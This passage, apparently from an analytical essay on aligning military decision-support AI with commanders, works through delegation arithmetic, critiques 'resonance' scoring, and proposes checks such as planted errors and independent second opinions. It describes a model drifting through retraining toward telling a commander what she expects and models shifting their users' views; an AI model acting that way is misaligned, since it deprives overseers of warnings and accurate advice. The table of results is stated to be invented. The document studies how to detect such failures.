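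Suppose a commander who values each bridge at 300 casualties faces many choices between two attacks, one of which is 20 percentage points more likely to destroy a bridge but loses more lives. That attack is worth choosing if the bridge's value is above a break-even point, which is spread evenly between 0 and 600 casualties across the choices. A model that uses a value of 240 will choose differently from her only when the break-even point is between 240 and 300, which is 10 per cent of the time. These are close calls, so each different choice leaves her worse off by the equivalent of six casualties on average. Averaged over all decisions, the loss from misalignment is equivalent to 0.6 casualties per decision.

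Now suppose she misjudges the facts and picks the wrong attack in 5 per cent of decisions, the model does so in 1 per cent, and each wrong choice adds 30 casualties on average. Her factual errors then add 1.5 casualties per decision and the model's add 0.3. Delegating also adds about 0.6 because the model's values differ from hers, but the total of about 0.9 is still below 1.5, so she should delegate.

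Her uncertainty about the model could reverse this. If the model is equally likely to value bridges at 240 or 120, the expected loss from misalignment rises from 0.6 to 3.0, and she should make the decision herself. A model that values them at 120 disagrees with her three times as often as one that values them at 240, and each disagreement leads to three times the loss, so the loss from misalignment is nine times as large. Measuring alignment would be useful here even if it didn't affect her trust, because she would learn which of the two models she has.

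### Measures of fit and the resonance score

A record of accuracy does little to justify a plan, so Pfaff proposes measuring how well people and machines together fit their surroundings. *Representational fit* is whether the system gives an accurate and intelligible picture, shows how uncertain it is and notices unusual events, without sending so much data that the enemy can detect it. One of his measures is the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed events. If a model flags 50 formations as unusual and 40 of them are, its precision is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. If it misses another 20 unusual formations, its recall is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67. The F1 score is twice the product of these two numbers divided by their sum, or 0.73.

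*Inferential fit* requires the system's explanations to account for the evidence, agree with what the staff already know and reduce uncertainty enough for the commander to act. Pfaff suggests listing rival explanations, including that nothing unusual is happening, and having people score how far each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. For the armoured vehicles scattered across a valley, the list would include a feint and hidden air defences. This helps guard against a shared habit, because the staff have to score explanations their commander doesn't favour.

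*Adaptive fit* covers the quality of the resulting decisions, how well the system learns from them, and whether it can suggest other plans and goals. The last measure partly answers Benk and Sokol. Staffs would rescore every measure in each decision cycle and track how the scores change.

Pfaff presents these measures as proposals, and several rely on the staff's opinion. He would judge intelligibility partly by whether the output leads to "what commanders and staff would judge to be effective action", so a staff that shares the model's mistake would give the output a high score.

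Cognitive resonance, the score for how well recommendations match what the user wants and expects, has the same weakness. Putnoki and Orosz (2025) expect it to increase trust and confidence in decisions, and Pfaff treats it as a design standard alongside fit. But under this definition, a system could reach the maximum score of 1 by always recommending what the commander expects. She would then get no warnings, just as when the model makes exactly the same errors she does.

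Developers could reach that point without intending to. Suppose they repeatedly retrain a model on the recommendations a commander accepted, and she accepts 90 per cent of those that agree with her and 50 per cent of those that don't. If the model disagrees with her in 32 per cent of cases at first, and each retrained version reproduces the mix of recommendations she accepted, disagreement falls to 21, 13 and then 7 per cent over three rounds. Resonance rises with each round, even though nobody has checked whether her opinions were right.

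Pfaff retells a story about Natufian hunters who tried to preserve a gazelle herd by killing only males. They took the largest, the animals shrank over the generations, and the herd eventually stopped being a good source of food. A staff that keeps only agreeable advice could likewise find that its model has little left to offer. It would be safer to score each model's match with the decision maker's preferences alone, set a minimum score, and choose the passing model that catches the most of her factual errors.

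### Checks a unit can run

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends safeguards for military decision-support systems. It says commanders should set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system. Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly, and a responsible AI officer should record system flaws and user mistakes. These recommendations would give someone the authority to run the checks that an aligned model needs, although they don't deal with cognitive alignment.

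The most direct check is to plant errors during exercises. The organisers choose decisions with established answers and change a fact in some of them so that the model's advice is wrong. Some errors should fit the user's habits, such as a falsely reported feint for a commander who expects feints, and others should go against them. The organisers can also plant errors in the user's profile. If the model values the bridge at 150 casualties instead of 300 and the commander accepts its advice just as readily, she isn't checking whether it weighs the decision as she would. The organisers should tell everyone about the planted errors before anyone uses the advice for a real decision.

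A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Occasional planted errors may therefore keep staff alert, though too many would make them distrust a good model.

Officers should record their own answer before they see the model's. The organisers can then count only the cases where the advice contradicts that answer, which avoids the ambiguity in the West Point figures. Invented results for a group of officers might look like this:

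| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Aligned model | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

These officers follow the aligned model more often and would probably give it higher trust ratings, but they are slightly worse at telling its good advice from its bad, so their extra trust is not warranted. The organisers would need about 90 pieces of wrong advice from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 25 to 45 per cent. If one in five of the recommendations that contradict an officer is wrong, that requires 450 such recommendations per model, so units would have to pool their results.

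For important decisions, the commander also needs a second opinion from a person or model that has separate evidence and doesn't use her profile. Suppose she and her aligned model are wrong on the same 20 of 100 decisions. An independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time would object to 16 of those 20, and also to 16 of the 80 good decisions. Half of the objections would be false alarms, which is reasonable when a mistake could kill people, but probably not for a routine supply run.

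The evidence has to be separate because agreement is persuasive. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with help from AIs changed their answers more readily when the AIs agreed. This generally made the teams more accurate, but it can amplify errors when both AIs are wrong. Telling the second adviser to object every time would also be a mistake, because the commander could then learn only from its reasons and not from the fact that it objected.

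The profile needs checking too. A rising alignment score may mean that the commander has moved toward the model, as people's confidence did in the income study. The unit should keep her original profile, measure her again without the model, and compare her with similar officers who haven't used one. If only the officers with models have moved toward them, the models are changing their users. She may have learned something worthwhile from the model, so someone should show her both profiles when she is rested and ask which one she endorses. Telling officers how their forecasts turned out should also limit how far their confidence drifts toward the model's.

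Triage suits these checks well because experts can establish how badly a casualty was hurt. In a campaign plan, a unit can plant errors only in the facts and in the profile, since nobody knows which plan was best. The unit should repeat the checks when a new commander arrives, when developers update the model, or when it moves somewhere unlike the place where it last ran them. If officers too readily accept the aligned model's factual mistakes, the unit should use the model only to weigh estimates from another source.
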